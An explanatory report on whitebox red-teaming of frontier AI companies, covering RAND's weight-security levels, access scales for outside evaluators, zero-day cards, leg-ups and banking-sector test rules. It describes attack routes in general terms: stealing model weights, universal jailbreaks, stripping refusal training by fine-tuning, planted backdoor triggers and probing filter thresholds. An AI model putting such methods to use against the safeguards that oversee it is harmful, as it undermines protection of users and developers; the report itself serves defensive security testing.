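# Whitebox red-teaming of frontier AI systems by external teams

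## What is whitebox red-teaming, and what does it test?

Whitebox red-teaming is an authorised attack on a system by people who have seen how its owner designed and built it. The attackers report any weakness they find so that the owner can fix it before a real intruder exploits it. Computer security has long used red-teaming, but its application to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of their day, is much newer. RAND, a US research organisation, called for it in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how AI companies could stop thieves from copying their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's restrictions. RAND describes five grades of protection, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the last. At SL3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal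 employees, a company hires an elite outside team, funds it well and gives it the system's design and code.

### Red teams, penetration tests and evaluations

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms defines a *red team* as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an enterprise. The team aims to improve the enterprise's defences by showing what a successful attack would do and which defensive measures work. A penetration test is usually smaller. In the definition that appears most often in NIST's *penetration testing* entry, assessors try to get round a system's security features while working within set constraints.

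Red teaming and penetration testing often overlap in practice, but they test different things. According to NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a red team exercise goes further than a penetration test because it examines the whole organisation, including its ability to defend itself. A penetration test of a mail server produces a list of the server's vulnerabilities and may take place largely in a laboratory. A red team might phone an employee, persuade them to reveal a password, and see whether the security department notices. RAND's security levels follow the same progression. SL2 requires a review and penetration test by an accredited outside firm, while SL3 adds an outside red team and continuous penetration testing by the company's own security staff.

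Both exercises differ from a dangerous-capability evaluation, which estimates an ability, such as how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often want to test a model without its defences, because refusals and filters can hide how capable it is. They may work with a helpful-only model, a version from which the developer has removed the refusals. A red team that attacks the defences, however, must at some point face them as a real attacker would.

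Red-teaming also differs from evaluation in what its results prove. An evaluator has to consider whether the sample is large enough and whether the prompts brought out the model's best performance. A red team that reaches the weights has proved, without statistics, that a route to them exists. If the team fails, it has shown only that it found no route with the time and information it had.

AI companies and researchers now use "red-teaming" for a wide range of work, some of it little more than typing hostile prompts into a chatbot. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) contrasts this with the older practice in cybersecurity, where red teams start from a realistic account of who would attack and how, imitate that adversary, and report what they find through established disclosure procedures.

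### What the testers know

Security professionals classify tests by how much the testers know before they start. Suppose three testers examine the same login service, which checks the passwords of a company's staff, and receive materials divided as in IEEE's *Penetration Testing*. The blackbox tester receives only the target's name. The greybox tester receives limited access, such as an ordinary account with few privileges. The whitebox tester receives the full documentation, the source code and network diagrams.

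If the service contains a forgotten maintenance function that skips the password check under one rare condition, the blackbox tester can send requests for weeks without meeting that condition. The greybox tester can see pages that outsiders can't, and may notice a trace of the function. The whitebox tester reads the function in the code, finds the condition, and tries it on the running service.

NIST describes a standard method for penetration testing in which testers analyse the system with full knowledge of it, identify potential vulnerabilities, and then test which ones an attacker could exploit. That last step separates whitebox testing from a code review. Reading code turns up suspected vulnerabilities, but attackers can't exploit many of them because some other part of the system blocks the attack.

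NIST also defines blackbox, greybox and whitebox tests by how much the tester knows about the target's internal structure. A blackbox test assumes no such knowledge (*black box testing* entry), a greybox test assumes some (*focused testing* entry), and a whitebox test requires knowledge that is "explicit and substantial" (*White Box Testing* entry). The greybox category is wide, covering both a tester with one leaked diagram and a tester who has read nearly everything.

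A tester's knowledge of a system is distinct from their privileges on it, although people often conflate the two. ATIS's *penetration testing* entry preserves a definition from the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, a US Defense Department standard of the 1980s. It gives testers all the design documents, source code listings and circuit diagrams, but holds them to the constraints of ordinary users. IEEE's greybox tester has a working account but little documentation. RAND would give its SL3 team both knowledge and privileges, and lists the code and the employee credentials as separate items.

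### Two meanings of "white-box"

RAND's usage comes from this tradition. It says the team should have the system's design and code, calls this "whitebox red-teaming", and cites a commercial guide to the types of penetration test. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the term "white-box" differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) reserves it for access to a model's weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (which measure how a small change in each weight or input would alter the result), along with the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). The paper puts source code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results in a separate category, for which it coins the term "outside-the-box" access. Its summary of which access permits which technique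 lists the use of source code only under outside-the-box access.

Each usage suits the kind of system it describes. A patient reader of a conventional program's source code can work out what the program will do. The code that runs a neural network determines comparatively little of the network's behaviour, most of which depends on the weights. Casper and colleagues compare blackbox evaluation of a model to judging a program without reading or modifying its source code. For them, the weights play the role that source code plays for a penetration tester.

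A team that has studied every server diagram in the company but has never seen the weights has done whitebox work in RAND's sense, but has no white-box access in the sense used by Casper and colleagues. The reverse is true of someone who can compute gradients through the model but doesn't know which building it is in. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, where testers can run any procedure they like on the model but cannot copy its parameters. Full white-box access also lets them make a copy, which RAND's scheme exists to prevent. In RAND's kind of engagement, the team tries to obtain the weights, so a company that handed them over at the start would have little left to test.

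From here on, "whitebox" has RAND's meaning, and access to weights, activations or gradients goes by the name of model-internals access.

### Three things to attack

What a team should know depends on what it is attacking, and a frontier AI company presents three rather different targets: the networks and servers that hold the weights, the safeguards around a deployed model, and the model itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, draw similar lines when they list the risks an auditor should cover. They separate information security, which includes theft of a model, from deliberate misuse and from unintended behaviour by the AI system. (Their fourth category, emergent social phenomena such as addiction to AI, lies outside red-teaming in the security sense.)

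A weakness in the networks and servers is any route by which an unauthorized person could read or copy the weights, or take control of the systems that protect them. Examples include an unpatched program, an account with too many permissions, an unlocked door, or a bribed employee. RAND treats these as independent paths, so strong protection against one does not make up for a gap in another. An attacker can also bypass the protections on one copy of the weights by stealing a second, less protected copy.

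One of RAND's SL3 measures is an example of what a whitebox red team can test. It allows researchers to run their own code on the weights inside a secure environment, provided that the environment's total output stays very low, for example under 1 percent of the weights' size in a year. Any channel that the limit fails to count would be a weakness. An outside tester would not know that this arrangement exists, but a team with the design documents can check each connection against the limit.

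RAND's 2024 study covered the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, but not the misuse of legitimate interfaces. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. These reside in source code, documents and people's heads, and sometimes leak in a brief conversation. This makes whitebox work more delicate, because the code that the team needs to read may be one of the secrets.

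The safeguards are the refusal training, the classifiers that screen questions and answers, the account bans and the other measures that stop users from getting dangerous help. An attacker needs only a customer's ordinary access to the service, and a weakness is a way of getting help that the company means to withhold. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a range of forbidden requests. A blackbox tester who meets a refusal cannot easily tell what produced it. Casper and colleagues point out that such a tester cannot study the input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. A whitebox tester would have the design and code of each filter, and could see what text it receives and the score at which it blocks.

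Security weaknesses are harder to define in the model itself. A backdoor clearly counts, because someone has planted a trigger during training and the model behaves normally until it meets that trigger. Refusal training that is too easy to remove also counts, and Casper and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed it. A dangerous ability is harder to classify. A model that knows a great deal of chemistry is working as its makers intended, and its knowledge becomes a security matter mainly when ordinary tests fail to reveal it or when outsiders can unlock it. Source code is of limited use for testing the model itself. Access to the model's internals and records of the training data are better suited to the task.

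The two targets are separate, but a failure of security can let an attacker bypass the safeguards. Someone who steals the weights doesn't need a jailbreak, because the classifiers and account bans stay on the company's servers. According to RAND, the thief needs only the weights, the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), against a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. A good result on the safeguards is therefore weak evidence that a model is protected from misuse if nobody has tested the company's network.

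### The AL1 to AL3 scale

Charnock and colleagues have proposed a scale for describing the access a company gives outside evaluators. It has three levels, each of which includes everything in the level below. The table includes the scale's design information because that is the part relevant to whitebox testing, and omits its entries on training data and internal evaluation results.

| Level | Access to the model | Design information | Source code |
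|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and answers; the model's written reasoning; a helpful-only version; filters on or off | System prompt; list of safeguards; architecture of filters and monitors; refusal logic | Not listed |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, control over sampling, the probabilities behind each word, and the filters' responses | Adds configurations of tools and data access, and the settings used when the model runs | Not listed |
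| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, and full access to the filters | Adds architecture of the agent software around the model, filter thresholds, and employee access rules | Not listed |

Even the lowest access level, AL1, includes some design information. This is a little surprising because Charnock and colleagues label AL1 "minimal information", and their own classification of disclosures puts the architecture of filters one step higher, under "substantial". They include design information at AL1 because the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI expects outside evaluators to judge whether a company's mitigations work, which is difficult without knowing what the mitigations are.

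No level of the scale includes source code or plans of the company's network, so AL3 falls short of whitebox in RAND's sense despite its "white-box" label. It comes fairly close for the safeguards, with thresholds, architecture and direct access to the filters. For the servers that hold the weights, it includes little beyond the rules on which employees may have access. Charnock and colleagues built the scale for capability evaluations, so an AL3 rating is not evidence that outsiders have examined a company's security.

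Charnock and colleagues expect companies to mix access levels, for example by giving deep access to the model while disclosing little about its design. These levels are different from Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Deeper access is one factor that raises an audit's AAL, and another is less reliance on the company's own claims.

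## What does an external team need, and why?

A red team's needs depend on the attacker it has to imitate. RAND (2024) defines five classes of attacker by the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. It treats names such as "cybercrime syndicates and insider threats" as examples. Each of the report's security levels includes the requirements of all the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it must stop | Most resources behind one operation | Testing that RAND adds |
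|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Internal review at least once a year |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Review and penetration test by an accredited outside firm; rewards for strangers who report flaws |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | Elite outside red team; continuous penetration testing; tests of the buildings |
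| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state support | Outside team experienced with foreign intelligence services; attempts to get the weights out, starting from inside |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, infrastructure built over decades | Dedicated search for unknown flaws |

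From SL2 to SL3, the attacker's budget grows a hundredfold, and employees join the list of attackers. An insider has much less money and technical skill than a syndicate, but RAND groups them because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment.

The SL2 penetration test is fairly ordinary. An accredited firm does it before the company treats the system as secure, and RAND sets no conditions on the firm's budget or on what the firm may see. The firm doesn't need an employee's login because RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, though it warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

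At SL4, the outside team needs a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. SL4 also calls for two exercises that assume an intruder has already reached the weights. In one, software placed beside the weights keeps trying to copy itself and contact an address on the internet, which shows whether the isolation still works. In the other, people start at the server that holds the weights and look for ways to get information out. RAND doesn't say who should run these exercises, but it bars third parties from the protected area at SL4, so the company's own staff would presumably run them.

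SL5, the top level, adds a standing team of top researchers who search for zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not know about or has not fixed. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a separate design for running models in facilities that companies could build today with proven technology. These facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so it remains unclear how an ordinary commercial service would reach SL5.

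### The six conditions at SL3

RAND calls the SL3 exercise "advanced red-teaming" and sets six conditions for it, most explained in a sentence or less. Fuller reasons appear in the rest of the study and in Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), a podcast interview in which Nevo, the study's lead author, discusses security testing.

The team must be elite, which RAND defines as capable enough to imitate the relevant attacker. Its members will often have worked in groups that specialise in finding flaws, such as Google's Project Zero. They should know how operating systems work internally and have a record of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They need this skill because nobody has a checklist that proves a system secure. Nevo says the field advances mainly when someone finds a new kind of vulnerability and others work out a remedy, and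 that one badly written line of code can make an otherwise sound system insecure. A firm that only checks for known flaws may miss that line. The team also needs more than computer skills. RAND lists 38 ways of stealing weights, including bribery, wiretaps and break-ins, and Nevo wants a team that understands physical security and human intelligence as well.

Substantial funding allows the team to carry out complicated attacks. RAND doesn't specify an amount, but as a rough guide, it defines the attacker as ten professionals working for three months, or about 600 person-days, with a budget of up to $1 million. A red team may need more than that to do the same job, because a syndicate of this class already owns major attack infrastructure. RAND warns, mainly with states in mind, that one more operation costs such an attacker much less than building the capability did. A red team that has to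 develop new tools for a single client must pay the full cost of developing them.

The team needs the design documents and code because RAND tells companies at SL3 to assume that an attacker may have "spent more time researching the system than its developers". A hired team can't learn as much by watching the system from outside for a few months, so it needs the documents to make up for having less time. They also let the team check whether the code that touches the weights is simple and relies on as little external software as possible, as RAND requires.

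Employee credentials let the team test what one dishonest employee, or an intruder using that employee's account, could do. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass this rule. A team logged in as one engineer can test whether that engineer could change the code without the required approvals.

Nevo uses a simple calculation to show why trust in employees is a poor substitute for such a test. Suppose that 50 people can read the weights, and that the company can be 98 percent sure of each. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, so the chance of at least one leak is nearly two in three. The 98 percent figure is an illustration, and Nevo thinks it is generous. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that in 2024 hundreds of people had access to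 the weights even at the companies that took security most seriously.

RAND would also give the team any further access or information it requests, if that lets it test a different part of the system. Otherwise, one strong barrier can take up the whole engagement. A team that spends three months failing to get past the login service learns nothing about the storage servers behind it, which a real attacker might reach by another route. Nobody can list all of the team's requests in advance either, because the team learns about the system as it works.

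The last condition requires special attention to the interface through which people and programs use the weights, and to the system that authenticates them. At SL3 all authorised use must pass through such interfaces, and even trusted staff may not read the weights directly, so a flaw there undoes much of the other work. RAND notes that blocking code that copies the weights outright is far from enough, and reviewers must also consider what a user could assemble from many permitted requests. The condition also keeps the team from concentrating on easy targets, such as printers and meeting-room screens, and neglecting the part that matters most.

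### Imitating a stronger attacker

These conditions rest on a general argument that Nevo made to Rodriguez and Harris. A company can learn about an attacker from a test only if the team reasonably resembles that attacker. Half an hour of attempted hacking cannot show that a system will hold out against a state for the next five years, and a company that believes otherwise has a false sense of security. The *Response to NIST RFI Feb 2024* (2024) from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, applies a similar idea to the misuse of models. It asks NIST to recommend realistic simulation of well-resourced, persistent and highly motivated adversaries.

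At SL3, where the attacker is a group of ten, a company can afford to hire a red team that closely resembles the attacker. At SL4 it would have to hire 100 specialists for a year, and at SL5 a thousand for several years. Nevo considers that implausible and suggests granting the team privileges instead. A privilege is something the company gives the team that the attacker would have to work to get.

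One privilege is information about the security system, which saves the team months of working out how the system is built from its behaviour. Another is a set of credentials that match what a capable attacker could probably obtain. Credentials also let the team test the effects of attacks that would be unethical to carry out. For example, RAND's list of attack methods includes extortion. A red team may not extort its client's staff, but the company can give it the login of an employee whom an extortionist might have targeted and see what the team can do with it.

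Nevo's third privilege is a set of "zero-day" cards. When the team reaches a system it can't break, it plays a card and continues as though it had succeeded. In Nevo's example, the team gets three cards.

Unknown flaws are common enough to justify using the cards, even though this may look like cheating. RAND counts almost 30,000 critical vulnerabilities reported over a decade, and 21 high-severity flaws found over nine years in OpenSSL, a leading program for encrypting internet traffic. Attackers often find such flaws years before anyone reports them, so RAND expects a capable attacker to hold several at a time. States can also acquire them without doing the research. Nevo says that China requires any researcher or organisation with a presence there to report the flaws it finds to the government, which passes them to its offensive hacking units. A red team might spend months finding a zero-day,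 which would mostly confirm that zero-days exist. With a card, the team can spend those months learning how far an intruder would get after exploiting a zero-day.

Nevo gives no rule for how many cards represent a state attacker. If the company hands out too many, every system fails and the company can't tell a good design from a bad one. If it hands out too few, it learns only that it can stop an attacker weaker than the one it fears. RAND's requirements for independent layers of defence are a rough guide. RAND requires two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and the number rises because stronger attackers have more zero-days and other surprises.

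### Pay and surprise

Even a well-equipped team may lack a reason to try everything. Nevo argues that the team's pay should depend partly on whether it succeeds, which is unusual, and success needs to be defined carefully. Nevo has heard organisations say that red teams always get in but defenders always detect them. If the client judged those teams only on getting in, they had little reason to hide, so detecting them is weak evidence that the defenders would catch an attacker who did. A contract that rewards reaching the weights undetected would test both prevention and detection.

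When a client pays by results, a team that earns its bonus by getting in once has reason to try only the easiest route. RAND's demand for attention to the weights interface works against this incentive, and a separate reward for each route would too.

Surprise matters for the same reason as stealth. Nevo would keep reports on the team's activity from the security staff, because defenders who expect an intruder will catch more than they would in an ordinary week. Somebody still has to authorise the work and issue the credentials, so a few managers would know about the test, but the people who watch the alarms would not.

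Nevo also wants the team to be allowed to use a wide range of attacks within moral limits, including trying to enter buildings and approaching employees. For a government or the public to rely on the result, the testers must come from outside the company, because employees have too much at stake to vouch for their own employer's security.

### What the documents save: an example

Sharing documents and credentials gives an external team more time for attacks. In an example with invented numbers, a company hires ten people for 60 working days, or 600 person-days. Without documents or credentials, the team spends 350 person-days working out how the system fits together and 100 obtaining a login, which leaves 150 for attacking the interface to the weights. Documents cut the 350 to 50, which the team spends reading them and comparing them with the running system. Credentials save the 100 spent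 obtaining a login.

| Use of 600 person-days (invented figures) | No inside help | Documents | Documents and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning how the system works | 350 | 50 | 50 |
| Obtaining a login | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Left for attack | 150 | 450 | 550 |

Sharing documents alone triples the time the team has left for attack, to 450 person-days. Without sharing anything, the company would have to pay for 900 person-days in total to get the same attack time, 50% more than with the documents. Nevo calls privileges cost-effective in this sense, because the company replaces an expense with something it already has.

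The gain depends heavily on the assumption that mapping the system without documents takes 350 days. If the system were simple enough to map in 80 days, the team would have 420 days for attack without documents and 450 with them, so the company would gain little by showing outsiders its code. A frontier AI company's systems would probably take closer to 350 days to map, since they are large and partly custom-built, but the saving will differ from one target to another.

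More days for attack do not guarantee more findings. Documents can also mislead the team, because they describe the system the company meant to build. For example, a researcher's forgotten copy of the weights won't appear on any diagram. The team therefore needs to spend some time examining the actual network, much as a blackbox tester would.

### The objection that real attackers lack this access

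If such a team breaks into a company's systems, the company can object that real intruders don't receive the source code, a staff login and a way past any barrier that proves too difficult. It can argue that the team has only shown what happens when a company hands these over.

The complaint that whitebox testers start with information real attackers lack is fair for weak attackers. Someone with a few weeks and $10,000 is unlikely to reconstruct a large company's security design, and RAND does not ask for whitebox work at SL2. The complaint is wrong about insiders, because an employee already has a login and may well have the code. That leaves capable outsiders, and here past breaches support RAND's position. The breaches it cites include one in which the hacking group Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft and another in which intruders at Google gained the ability to alter source code.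 Logins seem even easier to get. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts about the theft of AI research insights, the experts rated exposed credentials and social engineering as feasible even for the weakest class of attacker.

Nevo replies that the company granted these privileges because it believed a more capable attacker could get the same things by other means, so it can't drop that belief once the team has won.

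A finding that relied on special privileges deserves full weight as evidence about a particular attacker only if the company matched the privileges to that attacker before the test began. If the team had more access than the attacker could plausibly obtain, it is reasonable to give the finding somewhat less weight. This affects findings made under RAND's rule about access on request, because the rule is meant to cover more of the system, regardless of what an attacker could get. A flaw that the team reached only through such access shows that part of the system is weak, but not that a crime syndicate would have reached it. A company can tell these cases apart if it records which privileges each finding relied on.

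The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs gave a much older answer in 1883. Writing about military ciphers, he argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. An army can change a leaked key in minutes but may need years to replace a whole system. By this principle, a flaw that is harmless only while nobody reads the code is already a defect. Secrecy still helps. At SL4, RAND itself tells companies to treat details of the weight security system as sensitive, since an attacker who has to discover them loses time. But the system's safety should not depend on that delay.

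RAND's rule about independent layers goes further than either reply. From SL3 upwards, a company maintains layers of defence that it believes would each hold even if an attacker completely defeated all the others. The red team tests every layer separately. If any layer fails, RAND counts the whole system's security as having failed, even if another layer would have kept the attacker out.

A team that starts outside and works inwards can't carry out this test, because if the outer layer holds for the whole engagement, the inner one goes untested. The company has to place the team behind the outer layer, even though the objection is that such access is unrealistic. Design documents also help, because two layers that look separate from outside may depend on the same login service, so a single flaw could remove both.

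A company can fail this strict standard even if no complete route to the weights exists. RAND justifies this by arguing that attackers will occasionally have a zero-day or a new method. When they use one to defeat a layer of defense, the company depends on whatever its tests established about the remaining layers.

### Where the conditions come from

These arguments are plausible, but the benchmark is based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies and the others mostly from government, the security industry and independent research. It drafted the levels, then revised them over several rounds of comments. It did not derive the six conditions from measured outcomes, such as the number of thefts at companies with and without such a team. RAND says the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and will probably need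 correction.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. At SL3, some wanted slightly more security, some slightly less, and others would have added or removed a few measures. They disagreed much more about the higher levels, with views ranging from SL3 being enough to stop every attacker to no system being able to seriously hinder the strongest states. They also agreed more about which measures belonged at each level than about which ones provided the most protection. A company with a limited budget therefore can't use the study to rank the six conditions or to work out how much protection it would lose by dropping one.

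Dan Lahav, one of the authors, has a commercial interest in the subject. RAND lists him at Pattern Labs, and *Securing AI Model Weights*, Irregular's web page about the study, names him as Irregular's chief executive. Irregular works in AI security testing, so it could gain business if AI companies followed the advice to hire elite outside teams. This is a reason to want independent evidence for the advice, though it doesn't show that the advice is wrong. Such evidence matters most for the call for substantial funding, which includes no figure or estimate of what the money would buy.

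### What changed in July 2026

In a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. They keep the five attacker classes unchanged, including their budgets. They also keep the 2024 levels for weights, now called weight security levels, and add a parallel set of insight security levels. To protect its insights, a company first meets a suitable weight security level and then adds further measures, so the six SL3 conditions still apply. Their reuse is weak evidence that they are right, because Nevo and another of the 2024 authors also worked on the new study, which again relied on expert opinion, this time from 20 participants.

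The main addition to testing comes at the fourth insight level. By then the company has divided its secrets into compartments, each with its own authorised people, systems and encryption keys. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for an independent assessment and red-team exercises for each compartment. The assessors look for ways across the boundaries, such as configuration errors, undocumented access paths, and routine work that moves information between compartments. They return later to confirm that the fixes work.

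The skills a team needs also change. Experts at the study's workshop considered human intelligence, or obtaining secrets through people, the most serious threat to insights, ahead of technical attacks. A team of only software specialists would miss much of that threat. Compartments also complicate the 2024 advice to give the team whatever it asks for. The fourth level should ensure that no single insider can obtain a complete set of the company's insights, but an outside team that had read the design and code of every compartment would come close to having that access.

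## How is an engagement carried out?

RAND's six conditions cover who should attack an AI company and what they should receive, but largely leave the company to run the engagement. The most developed rules for running a red-team engagement come from European banking. The Dutch central bank, DNB (2025), has organised red-team tests of financial institutions since 2016, and the European Central Bank (ECB) published an EU-wide framework for them, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes such tests compulsory for the most important banks and for some large payment firms, exchanges and insurers. DORA's term for them is "threat-led penetration tests", but they are red-team exercises in NIST's sense because they test staff and procedures as well as software.

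The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed binding rules. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains how to follow them but has no legal force of its own.

AI companies have published less about how they organise such work, and most of what they have published concerns models. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI recruits outsiders to attack its models and products, but does not cover attacks on the company's network.

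### Choosing the right kind of test

A company first has to decide whether it wants a red team. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes red-teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards and supplies data for later evaluations, from three other kinds of outside work.

In an independent evaluation, an outside lab uses its own methods to measure an ability, such as offensive hacking. In a methodology review, outsiders check experiments that the company has run itself. OpenAI chose a review when it tested how dangerous a malicious user could make gpt-oss by retraining it. Anyone can download the model's weights, but few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat the experiment. In expert probing, specialists try realistic tasks in their field. For GPT-5, experts worked through biological scenarios with a helpful-only model and scored how much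 it would help a novice.

None of these replaces an attack on the defences. Reviewers who check the company's methodology can find an error in its experiment, but they won't find a way past a filter without trying to defeat it.

### Naming the attacker and the claim

The team needs a claim that it could prove false, such as "No single engineer can copy the weights without a second person's approval." This claim identifies an attacker, a target and a control, whereas "Our security is strong" is too vague to test. Ahmad and colleagues similarly suggest starting each area of testing with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

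When a bank is tested, it first lists its critical functions and the computer systems that support them. For each system in scope, it sets at least one "flag", an objective that the testers try to reach. An outside intelligence firm spends about four weeks studying who might attack the bank and how, then proposes scenarios. The bank chooses at least three, which together must threaten the availability, accuracy and secrecy of its data. At most one scenario may depart from known threats, for example to test an attack that experts expect but have not yet seen.

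An AI company could store a harmless file beside the model's weights as a flag. The team could then retrieve the file to prove that it had reached the weights, without copying the model.

Scope is the easiest thing for a company to get wrong, because it has a reason to leave out the systems it worries about. The European Commission requires a bank to list every critical function, explain why it leaves any out of scope, and get the scope approved by its own board and the regulator. At OpenAI, staff usually set the first priorities because they know the early results, and outside experts then narrow or widen them. This is a sensible way to begin, but if the outside experts can't widen the scope, the test will miss the same problems that the people who built the system missed.

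### Permission and limits

Breaking into a company's computers without the owner's permission is usually a crime, so the contract has to define which systems the team may attack. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), written for the large banks it supervises, also lists forbidden acts, secure channels, procedures for raising an alarm, and liability, including insurance. Testers may not threaten, bribe or blackmail employees, alter data in an uncontrolled way, or endanger critical services. These limits matter because the team attacks live systems and could crash them.

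A company can authorise testing only on systems it controls. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, therefore requires a bank's contracts with outside IT suppliers to make them cooperate in the bank's security tests if they support a critical function. An AI company that keeps its weights in a rented data centre would need a similar clause. Otherwise the team could not test the supplier's equipment, even though a thief could attack it.

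Every ban on a technique leaves some attacks untested. The credentials that RAND recommends can partly make up for the ban on bribery. The bank's test plan records which techniques the team may and may not use, so that readers of the results can tell whether a defence held or the team was not allowed to attack it.

### Choosing the team

For a bank test, the external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red-teaming, and at least two more testers with two years each. The firm must supply five references and carry insurance against misconduct and negligence. Between them, its testers must understand the bank's business and know how to develop exploits, enter buildings and deceive staff.

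These are minimum requirements. A bank can meet the staffing rule with a team of three, which is too small to imitate a serious criminal group. RAND expects an SL3 company to stop a group of ten professionals.

The ECB requires the large banks it supervises to use external testers every time. Some other institutions may use their own staff but must bring in an external team for every third test. A mixed team counts as internal. The ECB prefers outsiders because employees are used to the bank's systems, and because they know what its alarms can detect, which makes the attack less realistic.

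OpenAI chooses testers to suit the model. For GPT-4 it prioritized expertise in natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it focused more on misleading pictures and bias. It may recruit individual specialists, academic groups or professional red-teaming firms, and it also considers testers' languages, location and background. With the wrong mix of testers, nobody can judge the findings. A specialist in elections, for example, can't tell whether a laboratory protocol would work. Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because testers need more knowledge to judge a more capable model's answers. They also warn that early access can give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

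### Handing over access

For OpenAI, access is mainly a question of which version of the model or product the team receives. Ahmad and colleagues compare four.

| Version | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, without safeguards | Early signs of new abilities and risks | Abilities that later training brings out; how safe the finished product is |
| Unreleased, with some safeguards | Refusals and other defences inside the model | Defences that the company adds around the model |
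| Unreleased, with safeguards in the model and around it | Most of the defences together | Enforcement against accounts, and detection of misuse |
| Released product | Everything a real user would face | Problems that needed fixing before the public had access |

The company can waste the whole exercise by giving the team the wrong version of the model. Findings from an early version may be obsolete by release, while testing the finished product can't show what the model would do if someone removed its safeguards. The testers also get instructions, which may describe the model and its existing safeguards. None of the four kinds of access in the paper includes source code, so in this report's terms the paper describes blackbox or greybox testing.

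Bank testers also usually start with little inside knowledge. The bank can tell them about the people, processes and systems in a scenario if a capable attacker with more time and no ethical limits could have learned the same things. In the ECB's experience, banks that share more relevant information gain more from the test.

Testers can receive a *leg-up*, which the European Commission defines as help or information that lets them continue along an attack path when they can't advance on their own and have no reasonable alternative. Lack of time is an accepted reason for giving one. A leg-up might be a login, a connection to the internal network, or facts about a target system. The testers list the leg-ups they may need in the test plan, with deadlines, and both the bank and the regulator's test managers must approve any later additions. The ECB rules out handing over the flag or switching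 off a security control, since either would remove the thing under test.

Suppose a plan allows four weeks of a twelve-week test for obtaining an employee's login. The team fails, the bank supplies an ordinary account, and the team reaches the flag in week ten. The team can then report that the outer defences held against it for four weeks and that it got past the inner ones. Without the leg-up, the bank would have learned nothing about the inner defences. If the bank had taken three weeks to create the account, the team would have had five weeks to test them instead of eight.

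Leg-ups resemble the "zero-day" cards that Nevo proposed, except that a team can play a card whenever it chooses but must show that it is stuck to get a leg-up. The leg-up system therefore produces better evidence about the outer defences, while RAND's whitebox approach leaves more time for the inner ones. An AI company could combine the two by sharing its design and code on the first day and holding back the credentials until the team has tried to get some itself.

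### Deciding who knows

A small group of the bank's own staff, the *control team*, manages the test. The defenders, or *blue team*, don't know about it, and everyone involved uses a code name where possible. At least one member of the control team is senior enough to hear about any alarm the defenders raise. That person can see whether the defenders noticed the attack, and can stop them from calling the police.

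If the secret gets out, the test can still find vulnerabilities, but it is poor evidence of how well the defenders detect attacks, and the ECB may refuse to certify it. If the defenders catch the testers unaided, they have shown that part of the defence works, and the control team proposes a way to continue in secret. As a last resort, and with the regulator's approval, the testers and defenders continue together in the open, which security professionals call *purple teaming*.

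Secrecy matters less when the target is an automatic safeguard, because a classifier gives a question the same score whether or not the company's staff know about the test. But the people who review suspicious accounts might recognise the testers' accounts and leave them alone, and then the test can't show how quickly the company would ban a real misuser.

### The active phase

The active phase of a bank test must last at least 12 weeks, and longer if the scope or the number of institutions requires it. The testers report progress at least weekly. They may improvise a new route to a flag, but need approval to change the flags, the target systems or the timetable. If they find a flaw that puts the bank in immediate danger, the control team arranges a repair at once and reveals as little as it can about the test.

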